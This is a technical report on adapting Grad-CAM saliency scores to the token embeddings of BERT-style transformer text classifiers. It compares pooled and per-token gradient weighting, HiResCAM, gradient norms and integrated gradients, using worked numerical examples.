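# Grad-CAM on token embeddings: scoring and normalising token importance in transformer text classifiers

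## Grad-CAM on images and the parts of a text classifier

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, shows which parts of an input raised a neural network's score for a particular class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced it for convolutional neural networks, a family of image classifiers, and its output is a heatmap over the picture. The method needs only the intermediate values a network computes and the gradients of the class score with respect to those values. A transformer that classifies text has both, so Grad-CAM can also give every word of a sentence a saliency score, which measures how much the word mattered for one prediction. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, credit AttCAT, a 2022 method, as the first adaptation of Grad-CAM to transformer text classifiers.

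However, the name Grad-CAM can refer to many different formulas when the method is applied to transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to image transformers. Only 26 of them justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did. The review also counts well over 100 plausible ways to compute the heatmap for a single standard model. Text transformers have the same internal structure and leave most of the same choices open. These choices are easier to see by comparison with the original Grad-CAM, where the network's design largely determined them.

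### Class activation mapping

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. The filter's index is called the channel. Filters in early layers respond to local features such as edges, and those in late layers to larger structures such as parts of objects.

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks with a particular ending. In these networks the last feature maps go through global average pooling, which reduces each map to a single number, and one linear layer turns those numbers into class scores. Let $f_k(p)$ be the value of map $k$ at position $p$ of the grid, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and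 colleagues write the pooling as a sum and leave out the bias, so the score for the class is

$$S_c=\sum_k\Big(w_k^c\sum_p f_k(p)\Big)=\sum_p\Big(\sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)\Big).$$

Swapping the two sums changes nothing in the total, but it isolates the share of each position, and that share is the class activation map:

$$M_c(p)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(p).$$

The values of the map add up exactly to the class score, so CAM splits up the last step of the computation without approximation.

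The method requires a particular architecture, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers of existing networks with average pooling and retrain on 1.3 million images. This usually made classification one or two percentage points worse. The maps could locate objects even though no training image came with a box around its object. When the researchers drew a box around the brightest region and allowed five guesses per image, their best network had a localisation error of 43% on the ImageNet validation images.

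### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the need to rebuild the network, because it reads the weights off the gradient. The network first processes the image as usual and produces a logit $y^c$ for each class, the raw score before a softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Backpropagation then yields the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to every number in the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each derivative is a local rate of change: how fast the logit would rise if that one number rose slightly. Write $A^k$ for map $k$, $A^k_p$ for its value at position $p$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Averaging a map's derivatives over all positions leaves one weight per channel,

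$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p},$$

and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, after a ReLU function has set every negative value to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For AlexNet and VGG in the paper, this grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so the last step enlarges it to the image's size and rescales the values for display.

Suppose one channel responds to pointed ears and has the value 3 in the top left cell, while another responds to grass and has the value 2 in the bottom right cell. Both are zero elsewhere. If their weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the top left cell scores 1.5 and the bottom right cell scores −0.8. ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the heatmap highlights only the ears.

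On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM and CAM agree apart from the ReLU. When pooling is a true average, the logit is $\sum_k w_k^c\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}A^k_p$ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to every entry of map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. Averaging these derivatives therefore gives CAM's weights divided by $Z$, and rescaling the map removes this constant factor. In networks with nonlinear layers between the maps and the logit, the derivatives describe only small changes around the given image, and the map no longer adds up to the logit. The derivatives also vary across positions, so averaging them may introduce error.

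Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers capture more of what an object is, but the fully connected layers at the end discard its location. The heatmaps got steadily worse at shallower layers, though the evidence for this is example images for the class "tiger cat", not a measured score.

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU because a heatmap for "cat" should show evidence for a cat, and regions with negative values probably belong to some other class. Removing the ReLU raised localisation error on ImageNet (one guess per image) from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the sign of the evidence doesn't always matter this much. In the same set of trials, replacing each derivative with its absolute value, which erases the difference between evidence for and against, gave an error of 58.19%, slightly lower than with the standard method. Selvaraju and colleagues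 point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a map can tell two classes apart.

Grad-CAM was designed to tell classes apart. Guided backpropagation, an earlier technique that traces gradients back to individual pixels, gave almost the same picture for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both. Grad-CAM's heatmaps differ by class, and they can reveal when a model is right for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on their test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. The researchers then added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained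 network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

They also checked the heatmaps against occlusion, masking one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the class score fell. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three, but it was still low enough to leave a lot of disagreement about which patches matter.

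### Inside a transformer text classifier

The text classifiers in this report follow *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which pre-trains a transformer on unlabelled text, then adds one output layer and fine-tunes the model for a task. BERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. *TabiBERT* (2025) still describes encoders as the standard tool for classification, where running efficiently matters more than generating text.

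A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a row in the embedding table, a large matrix of learned numbers. That row is a vector, 768 numbers long in the base version of BERT. At this stage the word "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. BERT then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment it belongs to, as *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes. ModernBERT, a recent redesign, has no position vector at the input, according to *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026); it adds position information later by rotating vectors inside the attention step. "The embedding" of a token can thus mean either the row from the table or its sum with the other vectors, so anyone reporting a saliency score has to specify which they used.

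Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps the vectors in a steady range. It handles one token at a time. For a vector $h$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_k=g_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{\sigma}+b_k,$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are a learned scale and shift for dimension $k$. (In practice a tiny constant prevents division by zero.) No information passes between tokens here. But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole vector, so a change in one entry alters all the others, with consequences for any score that multiplies gradients by vectors.

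Information passes between tokens through attention. Each token's vector gives rise to three more: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token takes from the second. A softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ the length of a key,

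$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps have a skip connection, which adds the step's input to its output, and BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition. ModernBERT normalises before each step instead, one of several updates that *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) lists. Base BERT has 12 such layers. After each layer, every token still has one vector, which now includes information from the rest of the text.

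The label comes from a token that stands for no word. BERT places a special token, [CLS], at the front of every text, and attention lets its vector collect information from all the others. After the last layer the classification head reads this vector alone. In the simplest design, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes out, the head is one matrix and one bias:

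$$y=W h_{\mathrm{CLS}}+b,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(y).$$

The entries of $y$ are the logits, which correspond to the class scores of an image network. Some heads are themselves small networks. For example, the classifiers in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* have two layers with a nonlinear function after the first.

### What carries over to text and what does not

Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) observe in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* that a sentence has one spatial dimension, while an image has two. They fed word vectors from legal documents into a one-dimensional convolutional network and obtained one heatmap value per token. The parts of Grad-CAM on images correspond to parts of a transformer text classifier as follows.

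| Grad-CAM on an image | Grad-CAM on token vectors |
|---|---|
| position $p$ in the feature map | position $i$ in the sentence |
| channel $k$ | dimension $k$ of the token's vector |
| average over $Z$ grid positions | average over $n$ tokens |
| coarse grid, enlarged to fit the image | one score per token, nothing to enlarge |
| late convolutional layer | any layer, or the input embeddings |

If $h_{i,k}$ is entry $k$ of the vector for token $i$, the score of that token for class $c$ becomes

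$$s_i^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c h_{i,k}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,k}}.$$

This is the pooled form of Grad-CAM, which copies the image formula directly. *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection* (2022) adapts CAM itself to text. It puts average pooling and a linear layer on top of BERT and replaces the image position in Zhou and colleagues' formula with the token position.

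Grad-CAM's formula can be applied to token embeddings unchanged, but much of the reasoning behind it no longer holds. Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern, so that its feature map shows where the pattern is present and a weighted sum of the maps is easy to understand. This reasoning still partly applies to convolutional networks for text. In the Grad-CAM variant of *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), each channel's value comes from a short run of words selected by its filter, and a person can read those words. A single embedding dimension offers nothing comparable, because a model can spread a property such as negative sentiment over hundreds of dimensions, and any one dimension can take part in many properties. Wall and colleagues make the same objection for vision transformers, where papers routinely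 treat embedding dimensions as channels. *TextCAM* (2025) also warns that channel weights can be less stable in some vision transformers because attention mixes the tokens.

Embedding entries can also be positive or negative, whereas the feature maps in Grad-CAM have usually passed through a ReLU inside the network. Their values are therefore zero or positive, with zero meaning that the pattern is absent, and only a negative weight can produce a negative contribution. In the earlier example, a weight of −0.4 on an embedding entry of −2 would contribute +0.8, and it is hard to say what pattern is present. The final ReLU still discards tokens with a negative total. For images, the argument for this step is that regions with negative totals show some other object, which has no obvious counterpart in a sentence.

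The advice to use the last layer fails for a classifier that uses only the [CLS] vector. At the final layer's output, the logit does not depend on any other token's vector, so the gradients for those vectors are exactly zero. Wall and colleagues found the same effect in a standard vision transformer, where heatmaps weighted by the average patch gradient went nearly blank at the last layer. Earlier layers avoid this problem, but their vectors already blend several tokens. The input embeddings each belong to one token but contain nothing about the context. The text classifier therefore has no obvious equivalent to the late convolutional layer, which offered a good compromise between meaning and location.

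The resulting scores are faithful if they reflect what the model used, and researchers usually test this in one of two ways. One way is to delete tokens in order of score and track the predicted probability, much as occlusion does with patches of an image. The probability should fall quickly when the top-scored tokens are deleted first and hardly change when the bottom-scored ones are. The same test can be run in reverse by revealing tokens one by one in an empty text. The other way is to train a model on data in which an inserted token decides the label, confirm that the model relies on that token, and check whether it gets the highest score.

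## Averaging the gradient over tokens or keeping it separate

Pooled Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all tokens, then multiplies each token's vector by that average. Another version multiplies each token's vector by the gradient at that token. In practice, people call both versions Grad-CAM, although they can rank the words of a sentence differently.

### Two formulas and an example

Let $E$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, in which row $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The gradient matrix $G$ has the same shape. Its entry $G_{ik}=\partial y^c/\partial E_{ik}$ is the rate at which the logit for class $c$ changes with entry $k$ of token $i$'s vector, and row $g_i$ holds the $d$ derivatives for token $i$. The pooled form takes the mean of each column of $G$ and uses these means to weight every token's vector:

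$$\bar g=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n g_j,\qquad s_i^{\text{pooled}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar g\cdot e_i).$$

The per-token form multiplies $E$ and $G$ entry by entry and adds up each row:

$$s_i^{\text{token}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot e_i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d}G_{ik}E_{ik}\Big).$$

Without the ReLU, the per-token form at the input embeddings has an older name, gradient × input. The same formulas apply to the token vectors of any later layer. Both forms need one forward and one backward pass, and they differ only in the last step:

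```
E = embed(tokens)                      # n x d
y = model(E)                           # forward pass: one logit per class
c = argmax(y)                          # or any other class of interest
G = gradient(y[c], with respect to E)  # backward pass: n x d

# pooled form
g_mean   = mean(G, over tokens)        # d numbers
s_pooled = relu(sum(g_mean * E, over dimensions))

# per-token form
s_token  = relu(sum(G * E, over dimensions))
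```

Take the text "not good film", embeddings of only two numbers, and the class "positive review":

| Token | Vector | Gradient | Pooled score | Per-token score before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| good | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| film | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The column means of the gradient are (−1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0 and (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. The pooled form therefore uses only the second dimension, which gives 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and 1 for "film". In the per-token form, "not" gets (−1)·2 + 1·0 = −2, "good" gets 1·0 + 2·2 = 4, and "film" gets 0. ReLU then turns the −2 into 0.

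The pooled form gives "film" half the score of "good", although the gradient at "film" is zero and a small change to its vector would leave the logit where it is. It also loses the negative evidence from "not" in the averaging, before ReLU has had any effect. To see where the score for "film" comes from, write the pooled score (before ReLU) as an average of $n$ products, $\bar g\cdot e_i=\frac1n\sum_j g_j\cdot e_i$. Here are all nine products in the example:

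| | Gradient at "not" | Gradient at "good" | Gradient at "film" | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of "not" | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector of "good" | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Vector of "film" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The per-token scores lie on the diagonal, and the pooled scores are the row means. The pooled score for "film" comes entirely from the 3 in the middle column, which means that adding a small multiple of the vector of "film" to the vector of "good" would raise the logit. The 3 describes the model's sensitivity at "good", but pooling assigns it to "film".

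Before ReLU, the two scores for token $i$ differ by $(\bar g-g_i)\cdot e_i$. They agree for every token when all the gradients are equal, and the difference can grow as the gradients become less alike.

The two scores also estimate the effects of different small changes to the input. If token $i$'s vector grows by 1%, the logit changes by about 1% of the per-token score. Dividing that same 1% of the vector into $n$ equal parts and adding one part to each of the sentence's $n$ tokens changes the logit by about 1% of the pooled score. In a model whose next step is to average the tokens, both changes shift the average by the same amount, so the scores agree. In other models the effects can be quite different, and it is hard to see why the second one should measure the importance of token $i$.

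Averaging still has an advantage, because the gradient at a single token can be erratic and a mean over many tokens is steadier. We can read the pooled score as a test of whether a word's vector points in a direction that tends to raise the class score across the whole text. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't show what the model did with the word at its own position.

Wall and colleagues describe another option for vision transformers: weighting every token's vector by the gradient at the [CLS] token alone. In a table of products like the one above, this selects the [CLS] column. In their example images, the heatmap often changed visibly when they switched between this weighting and the average over patches.

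Software can accidentally introduce another version. About a tenth of the papers that Wall and colleagues reviewed cited only a code repository for their method, so a library's conventions can end up defining the explanation. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, has a Grad-CAM function written for image tensors, which are ordered batch, channel, height, width. It averages gradients from the third dimension onward and sums over the second. Transformer tensors are usually ordered batch, token, feature, so the function averages over features, sums over tokens, and returns one number per embedding dimension. In the three-token example, it would return (0, 3), which has two numbers for three tokens. Swapping the last two dimensions before calling the function gives the pooled form. The function applies the ReLU only if the user turns it on. For the per-token form, Captum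 has a separate function that multiplies gradient and activation entry by entry, and the user then sums over features.

### The case against averaging

The main argument against averaging comes from research on images. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the per-token form for feature maps, with grid positions in place of tokens, and named it HiResCAM. They object that Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, which leaves the relative sizes of its values unchanged and either keeps all their signs or flips them all. If the network uses a feature as evidence for the class in one corner of the image and against it in another, the averaged gradient can't show that difference.

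They prove that HiResCAM is exact for one kind of network, in which a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. This layer has a separate weight $w^c_{k,p}$ for every channel $k$ at every position $p$, so the logit is

$$y^c=b_c+\sum_p\sum_k w^c_{k,p}A^k_p.$$

The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_p$ is $w^c_{k,p}$. The HiResCAM value at position $p$ is therefore $\sum_k w^c_{k,p}A^k_p$, which is the amount that position adds to the logit. These values and the bias $b_c$ sum to the logit. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average over positions. Suppose a single channel has the value 3 at two positions, with weights 2 and −1, so the positions contribute 6 and −3. Grad-CAM uses the average weight 0.5 for both and gives each position a value of 1.5, although the second position lowers the logit.

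The two methods give the same result when the network averages each feature map before the linear layer, as CAM requires. Every position in a feature map then has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives changes nothing. Draelos and Carin point out that widely used networks such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet have this design. On these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer produces the same map as HiResCAM, so the flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't show.

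To show the difference, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet and DenseNet without average pooling on 7,087 photographs. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the positions. The distance is zero for HiResCAM, as the proof guarantees. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the network and the class, so averaging does distort the heatmaps of trained networks.

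The distorted maps nevertheless looked better. Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects, averaging 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant. Draelos and Carin also had crowd workers compare the two heatmaps for 250 pairs of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmap larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlighting beyond the area the model used, which happens to cover more of the object. The same could happen with a sentence. If the pooled form spreads some of the score for "good" to neighbouring words about quality, the heatmap may look more sensible to a reader but be less faithful to the model.

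Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same weakness with a network that could not use part of its input. They trained an image classifier with a last feature map of 14 × 14 cells and permanently zeroed all weights connecting the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. As a result, nothing in the bottom 24% of the picture could affect the prediction. The classifier still labelled 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the block. They then assembled 100 test images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the blocked strip, and made 100 more with an image generator.

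Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animals. The strip accounted for 22.7% of the heatmap's total magnitude (Euclidean norm) on the assembled images and 21.6% on the generated ones. For six related methods that also give each feature map one global weight, the strip's share was between 18.5% and 55.8%. HiResCAM scored 0.0% on both sets because the gradient behind the block is zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simple network with random weights, one linear layer and its lower half blocked. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not blank, including the blocked half. This theorem is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than the experiment on the trained network. With random weights, the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected score is positive only because ReLU sets negative sums to zero.

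HiResCAM also made an error in this test, leaving the lower 61% of the image blank although the network had access to more than half of that area. Cells in the upper rows of the feature map depend on parts of the image further down, and enlarging the map to the size of the image ignores this. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells of the last feature map, and only roughly to regions of the image.

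### What remains at a transformer's input

For text, the input embeddings avoid this last problem because each row of $E$ belongs to exactly one token, but the main guarantee no longer holds. The proof requires the logit to be a linear function of the tensor, and base BERT has twelve layers between the embeddings and the classification head. Attention multiplies quantities computed from different tokens, and LayerNorm divides by the spread of each vector. The gradient at one token therefore depends on the whole text, and the products $g_i\cdot e_i$ generally do not add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks with more than one layer after the tensor, and they knew of no gradient-based method that had one for every architecture and layer.

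The per-token score still has a weaker property: it is zero if the logit does not depend on the token's vector at all, because the gradient there is zero. The pooled form lacks this property even in the simplest case, which is padding. Classifiers usually process texts in batches and add padding tokens to make them the same length. An attention mask prevents the real tokens from taking anything from the padding, so the padding cannot affect the logit. The pooled form can still give it a positive score, as it did with "film". Padding is easy to remove by hand, but real words that the model ignores are not, because nobody knows in advance which words those are.

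At a transformer's input, the per-token form gives a score of zero to any token that has no influence, but a zero score does not prove that the model ignored the token. For example, a logit might rise with the strength of the word "good" up to a ceiling. Above the ceiling, the derivative and the score are both zero, yet deleting the word would lower the logit. The terms within one token can also cancel. A vector (1, 1) with gradient (1, −1) scores 0, even though the logit responds to both entries.

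The two forms generally don't agree at the input either, because agreement requires equal gradients at all tokens. A transformer that averages its token vectors after the last layer meets this condition at that layer's output, even if the classification head has several layers, because each token reaches the head only through the average. The head still has to be linear for the scores to add up to the logit. Below the last layer, tokens affect the logit along different paths through attention, so their gradients need not be equal.

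If the head reads only [CLS], the two forms can differ even at the last layer's output. Only the [CLS] row of $G$ is nonzero there, so the per-token form gives every word a score of zero. The pooled form does the same if the average leaves out [CLS]. If the average includes [CLS] and the head is a single linear layer with weights $w_c$, each token gets $w_c\cdot h_i/n$, where $h_i$ is its vector at that layer. Apart from the factor $1/n$, this is the [CLS] weighting described above. Whether the pooled heatmap is empty therefore depends on whether the average includes [CLS], a detail that goes unreported. The nonzero scores are not obviously better than an empty heatmap, because $w_c\cdot h_i$ is, up to the bias, the logit the head would produce if it received token $i$'s vector instead of the [CLS] vector, which it never does.

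Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM applied at the input is the same as gradient × input. They prefer HiResCAM near the output because its maps there are cleaner and differ more between classes, and because it does not multiply by the raw image. Gradient × input on images had failed an earlier sanity check, producing convincing pictures even after researchers had randomised the model's parameters. These advantages come from the choice of layer, so they do not carry over to the per-token form on input embeddings. Multiplying by the input may be less of a problem for text, because a dot product with an embedding does not leave the outlines of objects in the heatmap, as multiplying by an image can. But a token with a long vector can still get a large score, positive or negative, from a fairly weak gradient.

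The evidence from images favours keeping the gradient separate for each token, and part of the argument still applies at a transformer's input. Averaging the gradient over tokens is closer to the original definition of Grad-CAM, but it has no justification at the input comparable to the one it has in CAM networks.

### The formulas in text methods

Recent methods for transformer text classifiers mostly use the per-token form, often without remarking that it differs from Grad-CAM. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, cite the original method and call their scores Grad-CAM scores. Written in the notation used here, for the token vectors $h_{i,k}$ of a chosen layer, their formula is

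$$s_i^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,k}}\,h_{i,k}\Big).$$

Hou and Castanon include no average over tokens, and they describe the gradients as weights for each feature "for each element of the output sequence". Their layer 0 is the sum of the token, segment and position embeddings. At that layer the method is gradient × input followed by ReLU, which would give the tokens in "not good film" scores of 0, 4 and 0. They mainly wanted to use deeper layers, for which they add a step that maps the scores back to the input tokens.

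*AttCAT* made the same change a year earlier. Qiang, Pan and colleagues first give the Grad-CAM formula with its average over positions, then consider a hypothetical linear model in which the logit is a sum of products, $y^c=\sum_i w_i^c\cdot h_i$, over the token vectors of the last layer. In such a model the right weight for token $i$ is its own gradient, so they multiply each vector by its own gradient, entry by entry. This is Draelos and Carin's argument in another notation, and it has the same limits. A BERT classifier with a linear head that takes only [CLS] as input fits the equation at the last layer, but the weights for all the other tokens are zero. The final AttCAT score also uses earlier layers, multiplying each layer's products by attention weights and summing over all layers. Qiang and colleagues leave out the ReLU to show whether a token counts for or against the class.

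Contrast-CAT (Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the per-token product and the attention weights but first subtracts a reference from each token's vector. The product becomes $g_i\cdot(h_i-r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the vector at the same position and layer for another text, chosen because the model gives it a score near zero for the class. In a linear model, this product equals the difference between the two texts' contributions at position $i$. The plain per-token form is the case $r_i=0$, and a zero vector does not correspond to any ordinary word.

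The earlier adaptations were for convolutional text classifiers. Grad-CAM-Text, the 2019 method from *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, explains a network whose filters scan the text in windows of two, three or four words. For each filter $k$, max pooling keeps only the strongest response $v_k$, which belongs to one short phrase $N_k$. Fully connected layers then turn these responses into logits. The effect of filter $k$ on class $c$ and the score of word $i$ are

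$$a_k^c=\max\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial v_k},0\Big)\,v_k,\qquad s_i^c=\sum_{k:\,i\in N_k}a_k^c.$$

Each filter has a single derivative, so there is nothing to average. On the filter's full feature map, this corresponds to the per-token form, with the ReLU in a different place. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the phrase with the highest activation, and every other position gets zero. Averaging the gradient would spread it over the whole map and wrongly credit phrases that max pooling had discarded.

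Grad-CAM-Text clips negative values for each filter before summing across filters, while Grad-CAM clips the sum. If a word belongs to two winning phrases with products of 3 and −2, Grad-CAM-Text gives it 3, while a ReLU on the sum would give it 1. Negative evidence therefore never offsets positive evidence in Grad-CAM-Text. To find evidence against a class, the method replaces the maximum in the formula with a minimum. Each word in a phrase also gets the phrase's full effect rather than a share of it. The scores work better for choosing phrases, which is their purpose, than for measuring how much a single word contributed.

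The 2020 legal-text pipeline of Górski and colleagues is harder to classify because their paper prints no formula for the heatmap. The paper cites the original Grad-CAM, which suggests the pooled form. The software extends HaebinShin's *Grad-CAM for Text*, code for a convolutional sentiment classifier whose documentation has no formula either. In the legal classifier, an average pooling layer follows the convolution, and then come fully connected layers. The two forms give the same heatmap if the pooling layer averages over the whole sentence, because the gradients at the convolution's output are then equal at all positions, but the heatmaps can differ if it averages over shorter windows. In either case, the heatmap explains only the convolutional network, which receives embeddings already computed by BERT or word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

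The missing formula could affect the paper's numerical results too. Górski and colleagues measured the share of tokens whose score exceeded 15% of the highest score in the sentence. The average share was 0.67 with vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.53 with a standard set of word2vec vectors. They took this to suggest that the classifier uses more of the sentence with DistilBERT. But the share can also depend on the form of Grad-CAM. In "not good film", two of the three tokens pass the threshold under the pooled form and only one under the per-token form, for the same model and prediction.

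## Signed products, gradient norms and the output that is differentiated

The per-token form, gradient × input, multiplies a token's gradient by its vector. Another common saliency score, the gradient norm, is the length of the gradient alone. The two scores can rank the same token at opposite extremes. The blog post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) shows a sentence in which the token "eastwood" scores highest under the gradient norm and lowest under gradient × input. Both scores also depend on whether we differentiate the logit, the probability or the training loss.

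### Sensitivity, contribution and support

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to a token's vector. With $g_i$ as the gradient at token $i$, it is

$$\|g_i\|=\sqrt{\sum_k G_{ik}^2}.$$

If the vector moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the logit changes by at most about $\varepsilon\|g_i\|$. Some researchers instead use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, which gives the same kind of limit when no single entry moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether the token counts for or against the class.

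Gradient × input estimates how much the token's vector contributes compared with a vector of zeros. Close to the given text, the logit is almost a linear function of the embeddings. If we extend that straight line all the way to $e_i=0$, we get

$$y^c(E)-y^c(E\text{ with }e_i=0)\;\approx\; g_i\cdot e_i=\|g_i\|\,\|e_i\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the vector. Moving a vector to zero is not a small step, so the estimate can be far off. The right-hand side also shows how the product differs from the norm. A token to which the model is very sensitive gets a score of zero if its gradient is perpendicular to its vector.

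Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the same product from game theory. The Shapley value divides a total among players by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of the others. Cai treats the positions in a layer as the players and replaces the model's output with its linear approximation. In that approximation, a position adds $g_i\cdot e_i$ to any group, so its Shapley value is also $g_i\cdot e_i$. This derivation gives the product a clear meaning, but it assumes that positions don't interact, and in a transformer they interact at every layer.

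ReLU keeps the positive part of the product, which shows which tokens support the class. In "not good film", the word "not" has a gradient norm of 1.41 and a product of −2, so its score after ReLU is 0. The word "film", which has no influence, also scores 0.

ReLU can remove most of a heatmap. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, left it out when they applied Grad-CAM to photographs of birds. In every image they selected for the comparison, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones. For text, ReLU would blank the entire heatmap of one example sentence in *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the open-source Learning Interpretability Tool. Gradient × input gives only negative scores for that sentence, the opposite of the other methods' results.

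In a classifier with a single logit, tokens with negative scores are the evidence for the other class. Applying ReLU to $-g_i\cdot e_i$ recovers them, so a single backward pass gives the evidence for both classes.

Some variants of Grad-CAM apply ReLU to each product of gradient and activation before summing, much as Grad-CAM-Text does for its filters. Cai argues for summing first, because only the sum estimates the position's contribution.

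### The zero vector, flat gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient × input compares each token with a zero vector, which isn't the embedding of any ordinary word. It doesn't represent deleting the word either, since deletion shortens the text and moves every later word to a new position. With BERT, the comparison also depends on which tensor we set to zero. Zeroing the token's word embedding leaves its position and segment embeddings in place, while zeroing the sum of all three removes them too.

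The location of zero in the embedding space is partly arbitrary. Suppose we add the same vector $a$ to every row of the embedding table and make the first layer subtract it. Every prediction and gradient stays the same, but the product changes from $g_i\cdot e_i$ to $g_i\cdot e_i+g_i\cdot a$. Two models that behave identically can therefore rank the same words differently under gradient × input. The change does not affect the gradient norm.

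Gradients cause a separate problem when a model is confident. A probability can't exceed 1, so its curve flattens as it gets close. The logit has no such limit, but it can still level off for an individual token, as in the earlier example of the word "good". When the output levels off, the gradient norm and the product are both close to zero. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial warns that there is no simple way to tell a token affected by this from an irrelevant one.

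Integrated gradients addresses this by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the real text. With baseline vectors $b_i$, stacked into a matrix $B$, and $m$ steps, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}g_i\Big(B+\frac rm(E-B)\Big),$$

where $g_i(\cdot)$ is the gradient at token $i$ when the model receives the matrix in brackets. With a zero baseline and a single step, this is gradient × input.

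If a token's vector is the single number 4, and the logit rises with slope 1 until that number reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 4 is zero, so gradient × input gives 0. On the way from 0 to 4, the slope is 1 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.25. Multiplying this average by 4 gives 1, the amount the token adds to the logit compared with zero. In general, with enough steps, the scores computed this way for all tokens add up to the difference between the logit for the text and the logit for the baseline.

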